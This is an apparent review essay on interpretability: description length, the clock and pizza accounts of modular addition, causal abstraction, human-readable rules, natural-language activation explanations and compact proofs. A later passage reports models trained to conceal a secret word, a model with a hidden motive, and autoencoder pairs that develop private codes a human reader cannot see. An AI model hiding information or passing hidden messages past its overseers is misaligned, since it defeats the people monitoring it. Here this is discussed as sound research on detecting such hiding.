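Researchers have been choosing parts by different standards. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) try to bring these standards into one theory. They describe a network as a diagram of boxes and wires, together with the function that each box computes. An interpretation gives each box a label in human terms. The labels must agree with what the boxes do and be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct each box's function approximately. "A mathematical function" would be a true label for any box, but it isn't detailed enough.

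Among the interpretations that meet these conditions, they prefer the shortest. They measure its length as

L(wiring) + L(boxes) + L(interpretation),

where the last term is the cost of connecting what the boxes compute with ideas the reader already has. Splitting a complicated box into simpler ones makes the boxes cheaper but the wiring more expensive. If the first two terms fall overall while the network's function stays the same, Gauderis and colleagues call the change a compressive refinement. It improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds to the third term. Massalin's sign program is a good example of one that might not, since it has fewer instructions than the ordinary version but takes far more words to explain.

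A computer can estimate the first two terms, but the third depends on the reader, and nobody knows how to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. This is correct but mostly restates the problem, because designing such a code requires knowing what is easy to interpret.

Gauderis and colleagues justify compressing anyway by appealing to a conjecture from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Roughly, the conjecture is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, provided the knowledge behind that behaviour isn't too complex. If so, people will often be able to recognise the regularities that a network uses to do its task, and compression should help to reveal them. Gauderis and colleagues stress that none of their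 proofs assume the conjecture. But without it, or something like it, there is little reason to expect that shortening the measurable part of a description will make the whole easier to understand. The pen strokes and the circuit for quotation marks are some evidence for the conjecture, and feature absorption is evidence that whether it holds depends heavily on the code.

They also need the connections between parts to stay manageable, and for this they cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into simple functions of a few variables each, whose number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. That number can still be in the billions. An ordinary network already consists of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Anyone can understand each of these separately and see from the code how they fit together, but nobody could follow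 all of them at once. A readable account therefore needs far fewer parts, each covering many of these steps.

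## Does a higher-level description explain more?

Abstraction is one way to cover many steps with a single part. It means describing something in higher-level variables that leave out detail but preserve the relations of interest. A small example is the block of weights in the comment under *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, whose rows are (0.588, −0.809) and (0.809, 0.588).

Someone who knows that the block rotates points by 54 degrees can predict, without multiplying anything, that applying it seven times rotates a point by 18 degrees (378 degrees minus a full turn), that applying it 20 times brings every point back to its start, and that a rotation of −54 degrees undoes it. With only the block's four numbers, however well compressed, they would have to multiply a point by them to see where it goes.

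People can also check such a label. The comment's figure of 36 degrees probably comes from confusing sine with cosine, since the cosine of 36 degrees is 0.809. If the angle were 36 degrees, ten applications would return a point to its start, but they actually take it to the opposite side.

The label "rotation" does leave out something that the four numbers contain. Because the entries are rounded, the block also stretches everything by about 0.01 percent each time it is applied. Nobody would notice after 20 applications, but after 20,000 a point would be more than nine times as far from the centre as when it started.

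### Parts lists and engines

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq wants a higher-level description of language models. He writes that he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A list of every plate and cable wouldn't help the scholar much, but a basic account of combustion engines would: fuel burns in a closed space, the hot gas pushes a piston, and the piston turns the wheels.

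That account is lossy, since it leaves out nearly everything that distinguishes a Corolla from a tractor. But it answers the scholar's question, and it also applies to the tractor. A mechanic looking for a loose cable would still prefer the parts list, so which description explains more depends on the question.

For language models, Bushnaq would like a sketch of a Python program that could talk and that he could write himself, without training a network. Some people who replied doubted that such a program exists, and one argued that he was measuring the wrong length because he should be compressing the trace. Another guessed that any short sketch would be disappointing and that an illuminating account would be extremely complex. The comparison with a Corolla also assumes that GPT-4 has something like an engine to find, but nobody designed it to have one, whereas engineers designed the Corolla's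 engine as a separate part.

Another reply suggests that language models are mostly large collections of heuristics, but that a network may learn an elegant algorithm if its task has one. Its example is modular arithmetic, which researchers have studied in great detail.

### A network that adds angles

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with about 226,000 weights to do this with 113 as the divisor. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got nearly all the others right.

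By their account, the network treats numbers as angles:

1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, so adding 1 to the number moves the point by k/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the two points to get the sum of their angles, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching rule for the sine.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is right.

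The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up their scores. With a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so the network could easily make a mistake. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because an answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another.

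The evidence for this account was strong. Only six of the 56 possible values of k, called frequencies, had much weight in the first step, and later steps used five of those six. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse. Removing everything except those five reduced its error by 70 percent, so the detail that the account leaves out was slightly harming the network's performance.

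The description is also short. Once someone knows the method, specifying the five frequencies out of 56 takes 22 bits, while the weights take about seven million bits. "Add and keep the remainder" is even shorter, but it leaves out the method. Nanda and colleagues used the angle account to find out when the network learned to add. During training, they measured how well it did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, before accuracy on new pairs jumped.

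### Later corrections

The least certain part of the account was how the network combines the two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied similar networks whose attention is constant, which can't use attention to multiply cosines. They found that such a network averages the two points instead. The midpoint gives the right direction, but it is closer to the centre when the numbers are further apart on the circle, so the score becomes

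|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza and the original one the Clock. The Pizza should fail for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because different sums can share a midpoint. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8. When they left a network only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it failed, as predicted, when the two numbers differed by particular amounts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent. For single circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained 75 percent.

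Even then, nobody had explained how the neurons turn the midpoint into these scores. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, each contributing one rectangle. This let the researchers prove an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. The limit was loose, at 48 to 70 percent, when the actual error was 3 to 5 percent.

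They also found that the complete scores of a supposed Pizza network fit the Clock formula better (R² = 0.98) than the Pizza formula (0.86). Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which makes up for the Pizza's weakness with opposite numbers.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the supposed Clock network, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc as in the Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally. Their proof assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, so the conclusion depends on measurements showing that this is nearly always true.

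A more abstract description covers all of these networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare them to the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several together leave only one. This description predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus (the divisor), and results from experiments with many moduli matched this prediction. The more detailed accounts of single networks didn't make it, although the abstract description can't be used to calculate a particular network's scores.

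The angle account also works for multiplication. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵, the product 2 × 6 = 5 becomes a sum of exponents, 2 + 3 = 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses these exponents to analyse a transformer trained on modular multiplication. Earlier studies had looked for waves in the numbers themselves and reported that such networks use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. A network can therefore look disorderly only because researchers chose the wrong higher-level variables.

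After all these corrections, the circles, the frequencies and, roughly, the final scores still hold, but the original account of the middle step does not. I think this is a fairly good record for an abstraction, though it took several years of work on a network that does one kind of sum.

### Causal abstraction

The dispute over the Clock shows that a higher-level description can fit a network's outputs without matching how it works. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. It requires a high-level algorithm with named variables and a map from the network's activations to those variables. Changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network should then give the same output.

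*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a simple task. The network receives four items and must output "true" if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm for this has three variables: whether the first pair matches, whether the last pair matches, and the output.

One can run the algorithm on the input A, A, B, C but replace the result of its left comparison with the result of the same comparison on the input D, E, F, F.

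| Input | Left comparison | Right comparison | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | match | no match | different |
| D, E, F, F | no match | match | different |
| A, A, B, C, with the left comparison from D, E, F, F | no match | no match | same |

To do the same in the network, researchers run it on both inputs and use the map to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the left comparison. They copy the values of those particular coordinates from the second run into the first, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. If the network uses this algorithm, it should now answer "same", although it answered "different" for both original inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

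This is a good test because a layer that has kept only the final answer should fail it. Both runs would contain "different" at that layer, so copying from one to the other could not produce "same".

### Can any algorithm match any network?

The test depends on what kind of map one allows. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which here amount to rotating or reflecting the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

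- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each of the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable, although the second and third can fail in some networks. The theorem covers only interventions that use values that some input could produce, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

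Roughly, the proof works because each input produces distinct activations. A complicated enough map can use them to identify the input, compute the algorithm's output, and set activations that make the network give that output. The map then computes the algorithm itself, just as a decoder can contain most of the information in a seemingly short description. With unrestricted maps, even a network that adds by looking up stored answers would match the algorithm that carries digits.

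The experiments used flexible but limited maps, which were often enough. In a small network trained on the comparison task, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, as one would expect if that layer mostly contained the answer. Nonlinear maps were nearly perfectly accurate in all layers. The most complex map reached over 80 percent accuracy even in a network with random weights.

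Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on working out whether Anna or Tom receives the keys. The algorithm's one inner variable was whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. In a model with 410 million weights, a complex map reached nearly perfect accuracy before training began and at every stage of training, although the model started to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps. Maps also worked for the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

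Not every match succeeded. One algorithm for the comparison task copies the whole first item into a variable, and its accuracy stayed around 50 percent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their maps' limited capacity. So the maps people can train in practice don't fit every algorithm, but they fit well enough that a high score is only weak evidence.

### What should limit the map?

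The simplest response is to go back to linear maps. In the 410-million-weight model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability, as one would hope. Linear maps are also less restrictive than they sound. The sine and cosine of an angle can be linear functions of a network's activations even though the angle itself isn't, so a linear map could still find the circles in the addition network.

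There is good evidence that networks store some information in nonlinear ways, which linear maps would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues still lean towards linear maps in this case but say they can't formally justify the preference.

Another option is to count the map's length as part of the description. A map for a random network has to contain nearly the whole solution, while a map for a trained network can rely on what the network has learned. The Pythia results fit this, because only complex maps worked early in training, but simple ones also worked by the end. Counting the length would also allow a nonlinear map when the network's encoding is nonlinear.

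However, someone has to decide how many extra bits a gain in accuracy is worth. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. They tried several remedies, including minimum description length, but didn't reach agreement.

One can also require the map to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with some names and tested them on sentences with others, and accuracy was low. The maps had passed ordinary tests on new sentences only because the names were familiar. Requiring success with unfamiliar names would rule out maps that memorise, but not maps that have learned a general solution to the task. Running the same search on an untrained network would help with those, since a map that works equally well there isn't evidence of anything the trained network has learned.

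I would use all of these limits together, because each misses something that another can catch. None guarantees a unique answer, since two algorithms could both match a network through short maps that work on new inputs.

### When do two networks work the same way?

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid part of this problem by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, without specifying the algorithm. They count two high-level accounts as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

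To test this, the researchers make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer and 1 if there is no consistent difference.

They tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. They wrote six algorithms for the task by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, and a sorting network paired with a counting network scored 0.01.

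The 0.43 makes sense because these networks use the same method at a higher level ("sort, then check") and different methods at a lower one. The disagreement over the Clock and the Pizza may also be partly about the level of description. Both put numbers on circles and add up scores from several frequencies, and whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes.

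On the task with the keys, the average similarity score was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, someone could study Pythia's 160-million-weight model and apply the explanation to the one with 2.8 billion. But the method compares activations only up to a linear transformation, so it depends on an assumption about how networks store information. It also requires knowing which parts of a network don't affect the task.

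Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers too easily treat one kind of evidence as if it were another. A network may represent information that it never uses. Ablating a part can show that it matters without showing what it does, and knowing what every part does still leaves open how the parts depend on each other.

In the addition network, for example, ablation showed that the network uses five frequencies. But it would use them under either the Clock or the Pizza account, so this result couldn't settle how it combines the angles. Settling that required evidence from cases where the two accounts differ, such as numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

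Hu and colleagues also recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 addition networks that differed only in their random choices. Most used three to five main frequencies, but the particular frequencies varied over the whole range. An explanation of how such networks add can therefore leave out the particular frequencies, although editing one of the networks requires knowing them.

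## How much depends on the person who reads the description?

Someone who knows no trigonometry would get little from the account of addition networks as angles on circles, however accurate it is. Other limits apply to everyone. The computer scientist Donald Michie argued that people can use a description only if it requires neither too much memory nor too much calculation, and he called the range of descriptions that meet both conditions the human window.

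Chess endgames show why both conditions matter. Suppose White has a king and a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, against Black's king and rook, and it is White's turn. There are 209,718 such positions. A table that marks each one as won or not won for White is about 26 kilobytes, and a program that searches ahead using the rules of chess can also be short. Both give perfect answers, but nobody can memorise the table or do the search in their head. Van Emden and Vellino analyse this trade-off in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* and suggest that Michie's window gives a hint of what a machine's representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human thought.

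Levin's measure counts only the logarithm of the running time, so it would hardly penalise the search. People, however, can't use a description that exceeds either limit, even if it is far below the other.

### Chess rules that people could read

Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, looked for a "brain-compatible" rule for this endgame, meaning one that a person could understand and check mentally on any position. The chess masters he consulted thought nobody could write one, because players can't consciously inspect most of what they know. But they could supply examples, so Shapiro had a computer find the rule.

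He used ID3, a program by J. R. Quinlan that turns examples into a decision tree. One small tree in the thesis is about when to use an umbrella. The first question is about the weather. If it is dry or blustery, the answer is no. If it is wet, the next questions are whether you are sheltered and whether you are already soaked, and the answer is yes only if you are neither. ID3 builds a tree from a few examples, checks it against the rest, adds some of the exceptions to the first few examples and builds a new tree. It repeats this until there are no exceptions left.

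The questions for the endgame were about features of the position. Many positions share the same features, so the 209,718 positions reduce to 3,196 combinations of features. 175 of those combinations are enough for ID3 to produce a tree that classifies every position correctly. That is a lot of compression, but the decoder also needs ID3 and the definitions of the features.

Trees that ID3 builds in one go can be completely correct and still opaque to people. A likely reason is that ID3 picks whichever question best separates the remaining examples, though a chess player might never ask it at that point. The tests that belong to one idea can also end up in many different branches. Size doesn't seem to be the main problem, since a tree built from 175 examples isn't huge and using it means answering only one chain of questions.

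Shapiro's solution was to have experts first divide the problem into named subproblems, such as whether Black threatens checkmate or can attack two things at once. ID3 then built a small tree for each subproblem, and the trees higher up used the answers as features. The resulting nine trees, on four levels, also classified every position correctly. Shapiro reports that the division further reduced the number of training examples, so by that count the readable version was also shorter, although the division also contains information, which the experts supplied.

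In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines (1995) later repeated this work with a more compact kind of rule that can state exceptions. A program then found a structure very similar to the one produced with the experts, and Gaines describes both as small and comprehensible. So with a better language for rules, a program can do some of the experts' work, though the features presumably still came from Shapiro's experts.

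Shapiro also had a practical reason to care about readability. In 1975 productivity at a Hoogovens steel mill fell sharply after the company installed a highly automated control system. The operators didn't fully understand how the programs made decisions, so they stood back until something was clearly going wrong and then intervened too late. The mill became less productive than plants that used traditional methods.

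### Can people use machine-made rules?

Michie later proposed a demanding standard for learning programs, ultra-strong machine learning, which requires the program to produce a rule that measurably improves people's own performance at the task. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* with a concept that, like "grandparent", is defined by how things are related. Participants couldn't learn the concept from examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the machine's definition. In another experiment, rules were harder to understand when they used helper concepts with meaningless names, so Shapiro's subproblems might have been much less useful if he had called them p1 to p9.

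Muggleton and other colleagues then asked whether a machine's rule can do harm. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) defines the effect of a rule as

E = C_ex − C,

where C is how well a group of people do after learning from examples alone, and C_ex is how well they do with the help of the machine's rule. The rule is beneficial if E is positive and harmful if E is negative.

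In the experiments, which used simple two-player games, some rules made people significantly better than those who learned by themselves, and others made them significantly worse. The proposed explanation is a "cognitive window" with two limits, much like Michie's. A rule can harm learners if it is too complex for them to take in, or if applying it takes at least as much mental effort as the method they would have used anyway. The second limit is easy to overlook because a short, correct and clear rule can still replace a method that worked better for the person.

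### When does shorter help?

Feldman's participants more easily learned categories that had short formulas, but they never read the formulas. Other researchers have tested what happens when people read the description itself.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either saw its formula or didn't. People who saw the short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they were no more likely to follow them when doing so would have helped. People who saw a formula were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, and the researchers suspect information overload. Predicting a model's estimates is one test of understanding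 it, but noticing its mistakes may matter more in practice.

What makes a description long also matters. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, gave people sets of if-then rules about fictional aliens. More complex rules generally slowed readers down, but newly defined concepts affected them more than repeated terms did. This seems to conflict with Shapiro's experience, since his subproblems were concepts that shortened each tree. The difference may be that chess players already know what a double attack is, while nobody had heard of the aliens' concepts. A named concept saves effort only if the reader already knows it or will use it often enough to justify learning it.

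In program code, names can be too short. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017) asked 72 professional programmers to find mistakes in code. The programmers were about 19 percent faster when the names were full words than when the names were abbreviations or single letters. Abbreviations were not significantly better than single letters. The three versions of the code work identically, but the longest was the quickest to understand because its extra characters connect the code with things the reader already knows.

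People may also prefer longer descriptions. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected about 3,000 judgments of how plausible various rules were. They found no strong preference for short rules and, in some domains, a weak preference for long ones. They connect this with known biases, such as people's tendency to think a woman is more likely to be "a bank teller and a feminist" than "a bank teller" if her description sounds feminist. This is a reason not to evaluate explanations by asking people how convincing they are, because irrelevant but fitting details could make a longer rule more convincing without helping anyone predict anything.

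Overall, shortness helps when it leaves readers with fewer things to keep track of, and hurts when it removes cues they would have used.

### What if there is no word for it?

Shapiro's experts had names for the ideas they needed, but people trying to understand neural networks may not. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that models and people have different concepts, so people need new words for the human concepts they want to teach models and the model concepts they want to learn. A useful word should be general enough to reuse and specific enough to convey something.

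In one demonstration, researchers trained new words that a language model can read in a prompt. One controls the length of its answers, and another makes its answers more varied. These words clearly work as controls, but length and variety are ideas people already had. It is harder to show that a person can learn a concept that only the model has. Someone could become good at using a word to get a certain effect and still be wrong about what the model associates with it.

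A new word also shortens the description by requiring the reader to know more. "Skewer" has six letters, but it is a good description only for people who know what a skewer is in chess.

Some methods look for existing words that match what a network represents, rather than inventing new ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one called the J++ lens. It uses a single linear map per layer to turn an activation into a list of word pieces, and it finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. Because the map is so simple, it can add little that isn't in the activation. But a list of word pieces can't express much about how ideas are related, and an idea with no good word piece may be left out or represented misleadingly.

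### Translating activations into English

Whole sentences can express much more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses English text in place of the dictionary entries.

The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one of the words in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor sees only this text and produces a new activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance

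‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

The text compresses the activation. In the open model Gemma-3-27B, an activation has 5,376 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 86,000 bits. The text has fewer than 500 word pieces, or at most 9,000 bits, and it was enough to recover 71 percent of the variance.

Nothing in the training objective requires the text to be readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output became garbled while the rebuilding improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and by penalising the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. Writing quality still declined steadily during training. The text is therefore readable because of the initial training and the penalty, while training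 to rebuild the activation mostly makes it less readable.

In practice, the texts have helped researchers make a correct prediction that they could check independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The texts for its activations mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, and even before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples combined a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

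In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been trained to conceal a secret word, so they knew the correct answers in advance. They had the verbalizer describe the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model. For most of the models, the descriptions revealed the word.

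### Does successful rebuilding make the text true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description's reconstruction score depends on whether it identifies the activation, which it can do while being wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right activation. If the second claim were instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the rebuilt activation might be just as good.

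Identifying one activation among 1,000 candidates takes only about 10 bits of information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result by Chalnev, whose similar method produced texts that were enough to do this 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good.

A text can be entirely true and explain nothing. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's early layers, so if the verbalizer quoted the original input word for word, the reconstructor could produce nearly the right activation by processing that input again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some quoting, but the verbalizer can't quote all of an input that is longer than the text's length limit.

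The best evidence that the texts capture something the model uses comes from editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in texts about even numbers made the model choose odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but point out that it doesn't settle whether the activation is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since all of these could respond to the edit in the same way. That seems right, but someone who wants to predict the model's choices may not need to know which it is.

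Individual claims are much less reliable than general themes. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a publicly available verbalizer for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. Activations rebuilt from its texts scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect rebuild. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2 percent of the changes made the rebuilt activation noticeably worse. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. But paraphrasing a text barely changed the score, while hiding its content words ruined it, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the gist. Many of the specific facts don't seem to be in the activation, in which case the verbalizer must be guessing them.

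Dingeto also found a more worrying problem in small artificial models, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor depended on. For instance, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the object in a story was a lamp, and the reconstructor would learn to rebuild the lamp's activation from "mirror". A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored the false statements but still relied on the true ones. The original reconstructor had learned what the false statements stood for, so part of the description's meaning was stored in the reconstructor, where a human reader couldn't see it.

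Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes, by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. These changes reduced the rebuilding score only slightly, so codes based on exact wording or order are unlikely. However, translating "mirror" into French keeps its meaning, so the test could miss codes of the kind Dingeto found. Replacing the reconstructor would be a better check.

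Better rebuilding does not always come with better explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the two improve together, using the language model Qwen3-8B and a range of tasks. In the first 100 steps of training, the texts improved on every task. After that, rebuilding continued to improve, but the texts became less informative about how the model was solving maths problems and about when a passage had been written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with details that helped more with rebuilding.

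They also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims and penalising it for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate with little harm to most other results. Doing it throughout training made the texts vague and full of hedges, which is a common way to avoid being wrong but leaves a reader with little information.

Anthropic's researchers use such tools but don't fully trust them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to describe a network's mechanisms completely to work that can help with safety soon. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. For the texts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend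 reading for themes rather than individual claims, and checking what they suggest with other methods. This advice fits the evidence fairly well. The texts are good for finding where to look, even if many of their details are wrong. They are much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because training doesn't reward the verbalizer for mentioning what an investigator cares about.

### Is an explanation relative to its reader?

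If so much depends on the reader, one could object that "explanation" isn't a property of a description. The same page would explain a network to one person and not to another, and researchers could defend any unreadable result by saying it needs a cleverer reader.

Whether a description of a network is true doesn't depend on who reads it or how clear they find it. Šekrst and Geld say their argument still works if what counts as an explanation depends on someone's interests, because an experiment on the network can show whether an activation has the role that the description gives it.

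Whether a true description is useful depends on the reader, and researchers can deal with that by specifying the reader. Muggleton and colleagues do this when they define the effect of a rule for a particular group of people. Choosing a reader is a bit like choosing a reference computer, which changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a translation program. A chess beginner who learns what a skewer is can follow more of Shapiro's rules, so two readers differ by at most the lessons that one of them needs. But the lessons can be much longer than the description. Shapiro cites an estimate that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 patterns. Researchers who claim that their short description explains a network should therefore say what a reader has to know already, for the same reason that they should say what is in the decoder.

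Increasingly, the reader is another AI system. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B tasks that included identifying the native language of people who had written English essays. It did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen from the essays alone, so the descriptions would have added less for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate why a model with a hidden motive behaved as it did. Given such descriptions, the agent could find the cause without seeing the model's training data.

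Such agents can read far more than a person can, so Michie's limits don't apply to them in the same way. But Wilkenfeld requires that a person do the unpacking. By that standard, if an agent reads a million descriptions and reports that a model is safe, the people who receive the report don't yet understand the model. They have a new, much shorter description, and they need to know whether they can rely on it.

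## How can one test whether a short description explains a network?

The trace of a network's computation is a description that anyone can check line by line, and producing it requires no understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that every network has this trivial explanation for every input.

A useful explanation has to do better than a trace, partly because much of the detail in a trace doesn't matter. In their companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a small change to a single weight typically leaves a network's performance the same, even though it changes the numbers in the trace.

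### Which length should get shorter?

Bushnaq wrote that he wanted to understand GPT-4's engine and not a list of its parts. A member of the team behind *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) replied that understanding comes from compressing the trace of running the network on all of its training data, rather than the parts list. On this view, that trace is the full-length explanation. A 17th-century scholar who knew about sparks and burning fuel could follow a frame-by-frame account of a moving car and would eventually believe it. The remaining problem would be holding the whole account in mind at once.

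Jason Gross, who led the project, makes the same distinction in *40*, a podcast interview by Filan (2025). The distinction explains why a ZIP file of the weights doesn't count as an explanation. A language model with 7.6 billion weights does about 15 billion multiplications and additions for each word piece, so its trace over a trillion word pieces has about 1.5 × 10²² steps. Zipping the weights makes the file a third smaller, but all of those steps remain, and unpacking the file adds more.

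A short trace isn't enough to show that a description explains the network. A table of stored answers needs only one step per input, and a distilled student might need half as many steps as its teacher. But someone still has to show that the table or the student agrees with the network, and unless they know something about how the network works, they will have to run it on every input anyway. Gross and colleagues therefore measure the length of a proof about the network itself.

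### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, and on average they get 99.92 percent of lists right. The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible lists.

The obvious way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every list, which takes about a minute and a half. Each additional number multiplies the work by at least 64, so for lists of ten numbers the same computer would need about 200,000 years. One could check only some of the lists and count the rest as wrong, but a proof half as long guarantees only about half the accuracy. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee more accuracy with a proof of the same length.

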